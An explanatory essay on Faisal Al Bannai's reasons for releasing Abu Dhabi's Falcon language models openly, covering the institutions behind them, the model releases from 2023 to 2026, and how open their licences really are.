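# Faisal Al Bannai's case for releasing Abu Dhabi's Falcon models openly

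## Who is Faisal Al Bannai, and what are the Falcon models?

Faisal Al Bannai is an Emirati businessman and official who runs the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which directs and funds technology research for the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Falcon is a family of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre inside ATRC, builds the models. In May 2023, TII put its first Falcon models online for anyone to download. At the time, OpenAI and Google let people use their best models only through their own services. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in March 2024 that the decision to release Falcon openly was Al Bannai's.

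### From phone distribution to government

Al Bannai came to AI from trade. He took degrees in finance and shipping, then founded Axiom Telecom, a mobile phone distributor. Axiom is the largest distributor of mobile devices in the Middle East, with a turnover of $2.5 billion a year, according to EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai* (2025), an official biography. TIME, which profiled him for its 2024 list of influential people in AI, reports that he got his start importing smartphones to the region in the early 2000s. He also founded DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company that is mentioned in Gulf Business' *Faisal Al Bannai* (2022) but not in the EDGE biography.

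Abu Dhabi's government founded EDGE, a defence company that makes and exports weapon systems, electronic warfare equipment and cyber defences. Al Bannai was its chief executive and managing director before he became executive chairman of its board in January 2022. He still chaired EDGE when Abu Dhabi released Falcon 40B openly, as Reuters noted in a report that The Express Tribune published as *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023).

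In April 2024, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, appointed Al Bannai to a third post, adviser for strategic research and advanced technology, with the rank of minister (The National, *UAE President issues federal decree to appoint advanced technology adviser*, 2024). This is a federal office, whereas ATRC belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

In late 2026 he holds at least two of these posts. On 7 October the state news agency WAM gave his titles as adviser to the president and secretary-general of ATRC, in a report that Al Bayan published as *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). His EDGE chairmanship is a little less certain. Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai, Chairman, EDGE Group* (2026) still listed him as chairman on 1 June. The WAM report did not mention EDGE, but it was about a new Falcon model, so there was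 no particular reason to mention it.

### The council, the institute and the companies

The crown prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, chairs ATRC's board. ATRC describes its work as setting the emirate's research strategy, bringing together the funding for it, and "driving policy and regulation". ATRC therefore both funds Falcon and helps shape government policy on technology.

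ATRC works through three organisations, listed in its *Science and Technology into Sovereign Capability*. ASPIRE manages research programmes. TII does the applied research, and its products include Falcon, cryptography software and rocket engines. VentureOne, the commercial arm, helps "monetize intellectual property" from TII's laboratories, according to ATRC's *About VentureOne*. It does this partly by developing young companies until they can license or sell something.

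One of those companies is AI71, which ATRC launched on 28 November 2023 to build specialised products on top of Falcon, starting with medicine, education and law. Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed launches Advanced Technology Research Council's new AI* (2023) describes the main selling point as control over data, because a hospital or a foreign ministry could run AI71's models on its own machines without sending sensitive records elsewhere. Al Bannai made the same pitch at the launch, saying in The National's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* (2023) that AI71 wanted to "bring back control to the owner of the data". He was AI71's chairman in early 2024, according to World Governments Summit's *H.E. Faisal AlBannai*, though EDGE's biography of July 2025 does not list the post.

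By May 2025 TII and AI71 had settled into separate roles. Amazon (2025), announcing a partnership with both, described TII as the creator of the Falcon models and AI71 as a supplier of tailored products for businesses. The general-purpose model is free, and AI71, TII's sister company, charges for versions tailored to clients. TIME reported that Al Bannai also saw a future for proprietary models, which the UAE would train on private data such as hospital records and offer to governments and companies.

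The government of Abu Dhabi pays for Falcon through ATRC. Perrigo, a journalist, put the cost of training Falcon at several million dollars and described a team of 25 computer scientists and a run on 4,000 chips. That figure covers training one system and probably leaves out much of the cost of running a research institute. In February 2024, TII set up a non-profit to support open AI projects and, according to TII's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (2024), committed $300 million to future projects. This is presumably public money too, since TII is part of ATRC, but the commitment doesn't show how much has been spent.

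### What a downloaded model is

An LLM splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and combines those with a very long list of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, by multiplying and adding. This produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them slightly, over and over, so that the model's predictions come closer to real text. Falcon 40B has 40 billion weights, and TII trained it on one trillion tokens.

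Nearly all the expense of a model goes into finding the right values for its weights, and copying them costs little. At the usual two bytes per weight, 40 billion weights take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model of that size at a useful speed takes specialised chips, but a model with one billion weights needs only about two gigabytes and will run on a good laptop.

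A closed model's weights stay on the owner's computers, and users send in questions and get back answers. The owner can record these exchanges, refuse requests, raise the price, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Someone who has downloaded the weights is not subject to these controls. They can run the model offline, so that nobody else sees their data, and keep the same version for years. They can examine its internal workings to measure how it arrives at its output. They can also train it further on their own material (fine-tuning) until it writes in a local dialect or knows a company's products. Most of the worry about misuse arises because they can also train away the maker's restraints, and the maker cannot recall the copies.

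Developers release a model's weights with a description of its architecture, the layout of the calculation, because the numbers are useless without it. The text the model learned from and the full recipe for training it are not included unless the maker publishes them too. Press reports in 2023 often blurred these distinctions. In May 2023, Kelsey Warner wrote in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* that Abu Dhabi had released the "source code", and treated the weights as an addition. The weights are the main part of an LLM, since the code that runs them is fairly short and much of it is common to many models.

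An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence allows them to do with them. To be open source in the strict sense, a model must also have a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. An open-weight model doesn't meet that standard if, for example, its licence forbids commercial use, bans certain applications or requires successful users to pay. Falcon 40B's licence initially required larger commercial users to pay a fee, which TII soon dropped. Falcon's makers often use "open source" for any model they publish, so the phrase in one of their press releases does not establish what the licence allows.

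### The choice in spring 2023

TII announced Falcon on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4. It initially presented Falcon as a "proprietary LLM" that companies and governments could install on their own premises (*Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM*, 2023). Nobody outside TII could use the model yet, and TII gave no date for when they could. As Warner understood it in *'Cheaper and faster' ChatGPT rival being built in Abu Dhabi*, TII planned to eventually offer the model to government bodies, start-ups and private firms so that the economy would rely less on the big foreign suppliers.

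Ten weeks later, on 25 May, Falcon 40B was free to download. The model's size and the amount of its training text were the same, but the plan for it had changed. Al Bannai had roughly the following options that spring.

Al Bannai could have kept the weights private, as the leading companies OpenAI and Google did. Warner reported in May that both companies justified this by saying people could use LLMs to spread misinformation or produce other dangerous content. They probably had commercial reasons too. When MIT Technology Review asked how much bigger GPT-4 was than its predecessor, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, declined to answer and added, "It's pretty competitive out there." *Falcon Ascends*, a mid-2023 article in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a leaked Google memo that described open-source development as a threat to the company's business.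 Misuse and competition were both reasons to keep weights private, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each one mattered.

He could also have released the weights for research only, as Meta had done in February with LLaMA, then the best-known downloadable model. LLaMA's licence covered only non-commercial research, and Meta approved applicants one by one, so a start-up could not lawfully build a product on it. Warner still described Meta as giving its technology away as open-source software, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was telling The New York Times that the open platform would win.

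ATRC took a third course and allowed commercial use as well. It told Reuters that most LLMs were licensed "solely" to non-commercial users, and that TII was now admitting businesses. This seems a fair rough description of the strongest downloadable models that spring. TII has since gone further, calling itself on its *Falcon 40B* product page the first entity in the world to open-source a model for both research and commercial purposes. That is wrong, because EleutherAI, a research collective started among volunteers, had released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use without royalties.

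Falcon's stronger claim to novelty was its quality. *Falcon Ascends* reports that Falcon cost less to train than LLaMA and beat it on the four benchmarks then tracked by Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models. TII says Falcon reached the top of the site's ranking within a week. Businesses could now sell products built with the highest-ranked downloadable model. ATRC added an incentive by offering free computing power, through VentureOne, to develop the best proposals.

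### The releases from 2023 to 2026

TII has brought out new Falcon models every year since. The table gives the main ones, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Date | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Falcon LLM, announcement only | 40B |
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B and Falcon 7B | 40B, 7B |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180B |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2, in a text version and one that also reads images | 11B |
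| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba | 7B |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 1B, 3B, 7B, 10B |
| May 2025 | Falcon Arabic | 7B |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 0.5B to 34B |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R, for step-by-step reasoning | 7B |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1 Arabic | 3B, 7B, 34B |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati, for the Emirati dialect | 7B |

The public could download Falcon 40B from 25 May 2023, so the decision to give the models away must have been made by then. Perrigo wrote in TIME that Falcon "was publicly released last September", a widely repeated date, but September 2023 is when Falcon 180B came out. This matters when reading Al Bannai's later accounts of his reasoning, because by September he had already seen how the world received the smaller model.

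The last entry, Falcon-Emirati, also differs from most of the others in that WAM's report gives a chat service, Falcon Chat, as the way to use it and does not mention a download.

Falcon 180B, from 2023, remains the largest of the models, and no later model in the table exceeds 34 billion parameters. TII's staff describe the move to smaller models as deliberate. Hakim Hacid, its chief AI researcher, said in Capacity's *Inside Falcon*, an interview from around the start of 2025, that many people lack access to high-end chips and that TII wanted models that would run on consumer devices. Some of the Falcon 3 models work offline on a laptop. Falcon Mamba also replaced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all well-known LLMs, with one that needs less memory for long texts, and Falcon-H1 combines the two architectures.

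In 2024, Al Bannai told TIME that he was also working on a larger model that could handle more than text and would compete with models like OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of the main Falcon releases since then fits that description.

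## What reasons has he given for releasing Falcon openly?

Al Bannai has given four main reasons for releasing Falcon openly. He says it widens access to LLMs, lets users keep control of their data, has built the UAE's reputation in AI, and gives countries an alternative to the large AI companies. These reasons come from launch statements, a conference speech and a handful of interviews. Press offices often draft the quotations in launch statements for officials to approve, so his answers to reporters are probably closer to what he thinks, but TIME's reporters paraphrased some of the most important reasoning.

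### Access

When Falcon 40B came out in May 2023, Al Bannai told Reuters, in a report The Express Tribune carried, "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI." In the Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement, he said that "we are disrupting LLM access" and that researchers and entrepreneurs would benefit.

Start-ups were now free to build on Falcon 40B, but they also needed the hardware to run it. Its weights would have filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on one of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips of the time, leaving no room for the text being processed. In practice, a user needed two chips or had to compress the weights and accept somewhat worse output. ATRC's offer of free computing power suggests that Al Bannai saw the problem.

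Falcon 180B, which followed in September, needs much more memory, about 360 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That takes at least five of those chips, and manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the model needs about 90 gigabytes, which is too much for one chip. A company could rent a server by the hour and a university might have a suitable cluster, but few individuals or small firms could run Falcon 180B on their own equipment.

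TII then turned to smaller models, and Al Bannai began to talk about access differently. In May 2025, at the Make it in the Emirates event in Abu Dhabi, he said that leadership in AI was "not about scale for the sake of scale". He said Falcon-H1 was for everyone, "not just the few", as TII (2025) reported. The hardware requirements support this claim. The smallest Falcon-H1 model has 500 million weights, takes up about one gigabyte and could run on a phone. The largest takes up about 68 gigabytes, so it fits on a single data-centre chip.

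However, small models are generally less capable. TII says that each Falcon-H1 model outperforms others twice its size, but the rivals it names are mid-sized open models from Meta and Alibaba, and it does not compare Falcon-H1 with the best closed systems. Although everyone can have a good small model, people who want the most capable models mostly still have to rely on a few providers.

Language was another limit on access. Falcon had no Arabic model until that event, two years after the first release, when Al Bannai said he was proud to "finally bring Arabic to Falcon". TII had built a separate Arabic model, Noor, in 2022, but Falcon, the model it was releasing openly, worked mainly in English and other European languages. Combs (2025) wrote in *Falcon Arabic* that there had been concerns about Arabic falling behind as AI developed.

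TII counted more than 55 million downloads of Falcon by May 2025. This suggests wide interest, but automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so probably far fewer people have used the models. Many others may benefit without downloading anything. TII gives the example of AgriLLM, a tool to help farmers make decisions in difficult climates, which Falcon supported in a partnership with the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation.

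### Control

Al Bannai made a longer argument on 26 November 2024 at the Open-Source AI Summit Abu Dhabi, which TII hosted. The Brandberries' *Abu Dhabi’s Technology Innovation Institute Inaugurates Open-Source AI Summit* (2024) quotes him as saying that people can use either a closed model, whose owner controls it, "including the data you give it", or an open one that "grows within the community" and that anyone can build on. He said AI was going to be part of the fabric of society, so "countries, companies, and individuals need to decide who controls it". He described opening Falcon as TII's contribution to the world.

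Al Bannai has cited data privacy since Falcon's first release. When Reuters asked him about privacy in May 2023, he answered that users ran the model themselves, so "we don't have access to the data going into these platforms". A year later, at the launch of Falcon 2, he said in a statement from the Abu Dhabi Media Office that he wanted "developers and entities that value their privacy" to have one of the best models.

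The technical part of this argument is right, because a hospital that runs Falcon on its own computers doesn't have to trust TII with its data. Business customers of closed models often have to rely on the owner's promise, typically in a contract, not to train on their data. That promise may be enough for many of them, and it makes the choice less stark than Al Bannai suggested, but they can't easily check that the owner is keeping it.

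The protection disappears if somebody else runs the model. People who type into TII's own Falcon Chat, and firms that use Falcon through an online service, hand their data to whoever operates the computers. The smaller models therefore fit his case much better than Falcon 180B, whose size weakened both the privacy argument and the access argument because many of the organisations that wanted to use it would have had to rent machines.

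Even a user who runs Falcon entirely in-house depends on TII. TII chose the training text, which largely determines what the model knows and which languages it handles well. Fine-tuning can change much of this, but few users could afford to train a comparable model from scratch. TII also decides whether there will be another Falcon, how large it will be and on what terms people can use it. Outsiders can publish their own versions, so a community can grow around Falcon, but Al Bannai slightly overstates the community's role when he describes the model as growing within it, because one institute trains every new generation.

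Weights alone also don't let users trace the model's behaviour to its causes. TII has published some of the training text, a web dataset called RefinedWeb. IFM, another Abu Dhabi research institute, went further in September 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026), IFM published its K2 Horizon models with their training data, code and copies saved partway through training, so that researchers could retrace how it made them. TII's Hakim Hacid was more cautious than Al Bannai at the 2024 summit. He called open-source AI the way forward but "far from simple", and listed control, policy, computing power and hardware among the unsettled questions.

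Hardware is probably the most serious of these for a government. Reuters' *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* (2024) noted that the US had pressed the UAE to choose between American and Chinese technology. In May 2025, days before Falcon-H1 launched, President Trump said a new agreement gave the UAE a path to some of the advanced chips made by American firms, according to Arab News' *UAE launches Arabic language AI model as Gulf race gathers pace* (2025). A country that runs Falcon on chips it already owns need not worry that a company will withdraw the model, but neither that country nor Abu Dhabi can be sure of getting the next generation of chips.

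### Reputation and talent

In interviews, Al Bannai has been fairly open about what the UAE gained. He told Perrigo that before Falcon "we were not on the map", and that "with 25 people, we did that". Perrigo paraphrases the reasoning behind the release: if the model was as good as the team believed, the boost to the country's reputation would be all the return the government needed. TIME's September 2024 profile also paraphrases Al Bannai as expecting the release to attract talent.

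These accounts are not independent of each other. The September profile quotes an interview Al Bannai gave in February 2024, shortly before Perrigo's article appeared, so both may draw on the same conversations. He was also explaining a success by then, and people tend to remember their plans as closer to the outcome than they were. But the Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement of May 2023 ended by saying the model was "set to boost the UAE’s credentials as a mainstream AI player". That is the government's wording, not Al Bannai's, but it shows that officials had reputation in mind from the start.

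Falcon does seem to have improved the UAE's standing, a good return on a training run that cost several million dollars. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Perrigo that the country was not well known for training models and that this changed "more or less the next day". Hugging Face benefits when more open models appear, so Schmid has an interest in praising Falcon. Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023) reported that the May release had surprised many, and Zhang (2024), who is critical of how the UAE governs data, wrote that Falcon made headlines around the world.

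The effect on talent is harder to judge. TIME's profile says the plan worked, but its evidence is rankings and attention, and it gives no recruitment figures. Emirati officials also hope sunshine and the absence of income tax will draw researchers, so Falcon's effect would be hard to isolate even with good figures. Recruitment was already part of Al Bannai's job before Falcon existed. Thomas, in *Man on a Mission*, quotes ATRC's founding aim of making Abu Dhabi "a destination for global talent in advanced technology".

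TII and ATRC prefer to talk about "democratising" AI, and Al Bannai has used similar language, such as "AI is for all". This is partly compatible with seeking a reputation, because a model becomes well known when many people can try it, but the two aims would sometimes lead to different decisions. An official who mainly wanted to widen access would keep publishing useful models even if they were unremarkable, and would prioritise cheap hardware and neglected languages. If prestige were the main aim, he would publish whatever could top a ranking, and might lose interest once the country was famous or rivals were giving away something better. Falcon 180B looks more like a bid for prestige, since so few people could run it. The later small models do more for access, although TII advertised their rankings too.

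Reputation also better explains why a government would pay for a model that foreign start-ups can use for free, since Abu Dhabi has no obvious reason to do so unless it gets something in return. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the UAE's spending on AI as an enormous bet on diversifying the economy and becoming the next technological hub. Falcon was a fairly cheap way to advertise that plan. Al Bannai sounded most like a competitor when he told Reuters at the launch of Falcon 2 that "we can still punch way above our weight".

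### An alternative for governments

Al Bannai also told TIME that it was important for countries to have a compelling open-source alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players". TIME reported that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had made deals with the UAE to use its models.

"Deals" may be too strong a word. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* says that Serbia and São Paulo signed memoranda of understanding at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. Such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and often don't commit anyone to installing anything. Neither that article nor TIME's describes a working Falcon system in Serbia, Uzbekistan or São Paulo. The government use TIME describes is in the UAE, where Falcon was being rolled out in the health system.

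Governments can download Falcon for free, so one that signs an agreement about it presumably wants help adapting, running and updating the model, which the weights don't provide. A government that takes this help from Abu Dhabi has a new foreign supplier, but it is in a stronger position than a customer of a closed model because it keeps the weights if the relationship goes wrong. Even a government that never uses Falcon might get better terms from an American company because Falcon exists.

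By 2024, however, this was an argument for open models in general more than for Falcon. Middle East AI News noted that Meta and the French company Mistral were also giving away strong models. In its view, Abu Dhabi's backing would help Falcon with other governments because the emirate was itself a demanding government customer. That is plausible, but a foreign government might also hesitate to build on another state's model, and Al Bannai hasn't addressed this in these interviews.

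### What he keeps closed

Al Bannai has never proposed to give everything away. When he launched AI71, which charges for tailored versions of Falcon, he told The National that the data held by the country's large organisations and sectors "is the fuel in the AI era". A few months later, discussing his plan to train proprietary models on hospital records and similar data, he told TIME that anyone can scrape public sources, but "the real jewel is in the private data".

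This helps explain why he could give Falcon away. A general-purpose model trained mostly on text from the public web gives its owner an advantage for perhaps a few months, because any well-funded rival can collect such text, but rivals can't easily obtain a country's medical records. Software companies have long given away a basic product and charged for specialised versions and support, and AI71's business is similar. Privacy is also a good reason to keep a model trained on medical records closed, because LLMs sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. TIME, however, presents his interest in private data as commercial.

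The plan is harder to reconcile with his promise, at AI71's launch, to return control to the owner of the data. A law firm clearly owns the files it uploads, but a hospital record could belong to the hospital, the state or the patient. TIME's profile does not report him saying whether patients could refuse. According to a longer copy of Perrigo's article, reposted as *UAE Is on a Mission to Become an AI Power* (2025), the Emirati authorities are more permissive than many Western governments about training AI on citizens' anonymised data.

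In the same article Al Bannai praises the UAE's "decision-making power" and says of checks and balances that "in many places it is overdone". He was talking about how quickly the state can act, not specifically about data. Zhang, however, argues that authoritarian government has helped AI companies in the UAE and China by letting them train on vast amounts of personal data. Falcon's general models don't depend on such data, so this is not an objection to releasing them. But the control Al Bannai describes benefits an institution that uses AI much more than a patient whose records help to train it.

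### The Falcon Foundation

Al Bannai's most concrete proposal for sharing control was the Falcon Foundation, the non-profit he announced at the World Governments Summit on 13 February 2024. He said it would help steer AI "towards greater transparency and accessibility". TII promised that the foundation would provide open computing resources for work on Falcon, help adapt the models to particular industries and bring contributors into "cooperative decision-making". Middle East AI News described the foundation as an attempt to copy the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system Linux on behalf of many companies, and to make Falcon a world standard like Linux.

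In principle, the Foundation would address two weaknesses in his case by paying for computing power that many users lack and giving outsiders some say over what TII builds. TII pledged $300 million, many times what Perrigo reports Falcon cost to train.

It is unclear what the Foundation has done since then. Al Bannai reaffirmed his commitment to it in May 2024. At the November summit, Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, spoke of continuing to work with the Foundation, and Hacid said it would be a partner in future summits. Fast Company Middle East, in an article from 2025 or later, still described the $300 million as a pledge. Events and statements of support are much easier to find than grants or decisions that outside contributors made.

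### His statements in 2025 and 2026

Al Bannai's emphasis has moved towards what the UAE can do for itself. In May 2025 he was still talking about AI for everyone, though he also said he was "prouder still" that the Arab world's best model came from the UAE. At the launch of Falcon-H1 Arabic, which Bernama's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) dates to 6 January 2026, he spoke of the UAE as "a global hub for advanced technology and responsible AI". In the longer version of his statement in MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic*, he called the resulting innovation "accessible" but did not mention open source.

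In October 2026, when TII launched Falcon-Emirati, Al Bayan quoted him as saying in Arabic that having these capabilities in the UAE gave the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. Again, he did not mention openness in the quoted remarks. His other appearances that autumn, also covered by Al Bayan, had less to do with Falcon. In a September statement on technology ties with Germany, he stressed competitiveness and putting research to use quickly. On 12 October he attended a presentation by TACTICA AI, which uses TII's technology to support decisions in defence, security and crisis management. In November, at a session on strategic national industries, he described an AI system for analysing satellite images and, in Al Bayan's paraphrase, called for sovereign technology and less reliance on imported systems.

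The occasions explain some of this change, since a speaker at a session about defence has little reason to bring up free language models. The Falcon launches are better evidence of a change, because openness would have been a natural subject there and he had stressed it so heavily in 2023 and 2024. He does not withdraw his earlier support for open source in any of these statements.

In 2024 Al Bannai was asking, on behalf of countries, companies and individuals everywhere, who controls AI. By late 2026 he was talking mostly about the UAE's own control. That control is a good reason for Abu Dhabi to build Falcon but a much weaker reason to release it, because the UAE could develop its model just as freely if it kept the weights private. Only countries that can't build such a model themselves gain independence when the weights are published.

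## How open have the releases been, and has his pledge been kept?

In November 2023, six months after the first release, Al Bannai said that ATRC made "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models", according to AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise*. He was speaking at the launch of AI71, the company that sells tailored versions of the models. He gave his reason in the launch statement, which the Emirati outlet Al Jundi carried: "only by democratizing these precious data resources do we truly benefit all of society". This reason is slightly odd, because he was promising to share models, and the only data he had mentioned was the UAE's centralised datasets, which AI71 was going to use commercially.

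He didn't define open sourcing or say whether every model with the Falcon name was included or how soon after a launch the weights would follow. The natural reading of "perpetually" is that the pledge covers new models as well as existing ones. It might only mean that TII will never withdraw what it has already released, which would commit TII to much less and be easy to keep, since its licences are irrevocable and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

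Whether TII has kept the pledge therefore depends on how it has released each Falcon language model since November 2023. In the loose sense of open source, anyone can download the weights for free and use them commercially. In the strict sense, the licence must also not restrict what people use the model for. Al Bannai probably meant the loose sense. Falcon 180B, the newest model at the time, already had a licence that fails the strict test, yet two days after the pledge Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2023) described it as "open-source and royalty-free".

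The table gives the terms of the main releases, including those from before the pledge.

| Model | Date | Licence | Royalty | Use limits | Hosting limits | Weights downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and 40B | 25 May 2023 | TII Falcon LLM License 1.0 | 10% of revenue above $1m a year | No | No separate rule | Yes |
| Falcon 40B, later terms (7B now has the same) | 31 May 2023 | Apache 2.0 | None | No | No | Yes |
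| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Falcon 180B TII License 1.0 | None, but hosts need a separate deal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B TII License 1.0 | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | August 2024 | Falcon Mamba 7B TII License 1.0 | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | TII Falcon License | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | None announced at launch | – | – | – | Not at launch, unclear since |
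| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | TII Falcon License | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | Probably TII Falcon License | Probably none | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | None announced at launch | – | – | – | Probably not |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | None announced at launch | – | – | – | Probably not |

### Six days of royalties

For the first release, TII (2023) added a royalty to the text of the Apache 2.0 license. Anyone who wanted to earn money from Falcon had to apply to TII for written permission. The royalty was 10% unless TII set a different rate. Once a year, the user had to report all revenue earned directly or indirectly from the model and pay the royalty on whatever exceeded $1 million.

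A company that earned $3 million in a year from a product built on Falcon 40B would have owed 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. A company that earned $900,000 would have owed nothing, but it still needed permission and had to send TII its figures. *Falcon Ascends* gives the same rate and threshold, but a reader could take its wording to mean that the 10% applied to the whole $3 million.

The royalty also applied to other models trained on Falcon's output, because the licence counted them as derivative works under the same terms. Non-commercial users who shared a modified Falcon also had to publish it in "source" form, which the licence defined to include training datasets. TII didn't meet this standard itself, since it released Falcon only as finished weights.

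On 31 May 2023, six days after the release, TII dropped all of this and put Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". The announcement quotes Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, as saying that waiving royalties "promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society". AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023) reproduces the full announcement, which does not quote Al Bannai, so it is unclear how much he had to do with the decision.

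Apache 2.0 let businesses use Falcon 40B without asking permission, paying or reporting anything, and gave them rights to any patents covering the software. However, *Falcon Models*, a list on TII's website, states that an acceptable use policy applies to downloads of Falcon 40B. This is probably standard wording, because the policies TII has published are for other models, and its homepage still gives Falcon 40B's licence as Apache 2.0.

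### Falcon 180B and the hosting rule

TII went back to a licence of its own for Falcon 180B in September 2023. This one had no general royalty but added two restrictions.

The first was an acceptable use policy that users must agree to. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids using the model to break any applicable law, exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings", spread verifiably false information to harm others, or defame, disparage or harass people. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same bans on the next user.

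The other restriction was on hosting. A company needed a separate licence to run a shared copy of Falcon 180B and sell other developers direct access to it, either to get answers from the model or to fine-tune it. Without that licence, it could still build and sell a chatbot based on the model, and could run the model on rented machines. TII says on its homepage that cloud companies may still lease computing power to a customer who runs a private copy.

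This rule made Falcon 180B even harder to access because it restricted hosting, the cheapest way of using the model. The model needs an eight-chip server, which a start-up that wants a few hundred answers a day would leave idle most of the time. A host can spread the cost of one server over many such customers, but it needed TII's consent before it could offer Falcon 180B.

In Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), Alek Tarkowski suggested that the hosting clause could be seen as protecting TII's relationship with Amazon. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was offering it to customers, apparently unaffected by the clause. Tarkowski acknowledged that the two had published nothing about their arrangement. He also expected the clause to have little effect on researchers and amateurs, who could run the model themselves. However, this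 requires eight data-centre chips, which few amateurs have.

### The licences since the pledge

Falcon 2, in May 2024, was the first release after Al Bannai's promise. Its licence was more generous than Falcon 180B's because TII removed the hosting rule, though it kept the use policy. The launch statement in Aletihad (2024) calls the licence "TII Falcon License 2.0", while the text in TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) is titled "Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0", but these are presumably the same document.

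Falcon Mamba came out in August 2024 on nearly identical terms. For Falcon 3 that December, TII wrote the TII Falcon License, a general version that it can attach to any model. Falcon-H1 followed under this licence in May 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*, but TII's information page for one of the models, *Falcon H1 7B Base*, calls it the "Falcon-LLM License". In January 2026, TII described Falcon-H1R as open source and publicly available through Hugging Face. TII built it on Falcon-H1, so it probably has the same licence.

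All the licences the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) wrote itself, from the first to the TII Falcon License, also require anyone who makes a public statement about a model built on Falcon to credit the institute prominently. Apache 2.0 requires people to keep copyright notices but not to advertise the original developer. The clause fits Al Bannai's account of what the UAE wanted from Falcon, since every product announcement would spread the institute's name.

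A more serious condition is that TII can change the use policy after somebody has downloaded the model, and users must comply with the latest version. TII doesn't seem to have used this power to tighten the rules, since the four bans in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 are the same as those for Falcon 180B. But Al Bannai argues for open models on the grounds that countries and companies should decide who controls their AI. TII can still rewrite the legal terms under which a foreign ministry uses Falcon 3, even though nobody in Abu Dhabi can switch off the ministry's downloaded copy.

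### Are these open-source licences?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that reviews licences, maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against people or groups, or stop anyone from using the software in a particular field. The Apache 2.0 licence meets the definition.

Open Future holds that Falcon 180B's licence does not meet the open source definition, because both the use policy and the hosting rule take away freedoms that the definition guarantees. Tarkowski compared it to the licence for Llama 2, which Meta also promoted as open source, and said that such releases dilute the standard. He called use limits a vital innovation that tries to address some of the risks of AI, but considered clauses against competitors more controversial. By this reasoning, the licences since Falcon 2 still fall outside the definition,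 but only because of their use policy, the restriction he objects to less.

The licence bans much more than harming children, so denying it the name "open source" seems more than pedantic. In a country where insulting the ruler is a crime, a human rights group that used Falcon to write such an insult would breach the policy, because the first ban covers breaking any applicable national law. The group might also breach the ban on disparaging others. Read literally, the ban on harming living beings would cover advice to farmers on killing pests. TII surely doesn't intend that, but a cautious company's lawyers would have to consider what TII does intend, which they wouldn't need to do with Apache 2.0.

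The European Open Source AI Index, a project based at a Dutch university research centre, reached the same conclusion about Falcon-H1. OSAI Index's *Falcon* describes the model's licence as "not an open license". The index applies a demanding criterion, which is that licences approved by the Open Source Initiative must cover the whole project, including the data and the training code. The TII Falcon License would also fail a weaker test that considered only the weights, because the use policy restricts what people may do with them.

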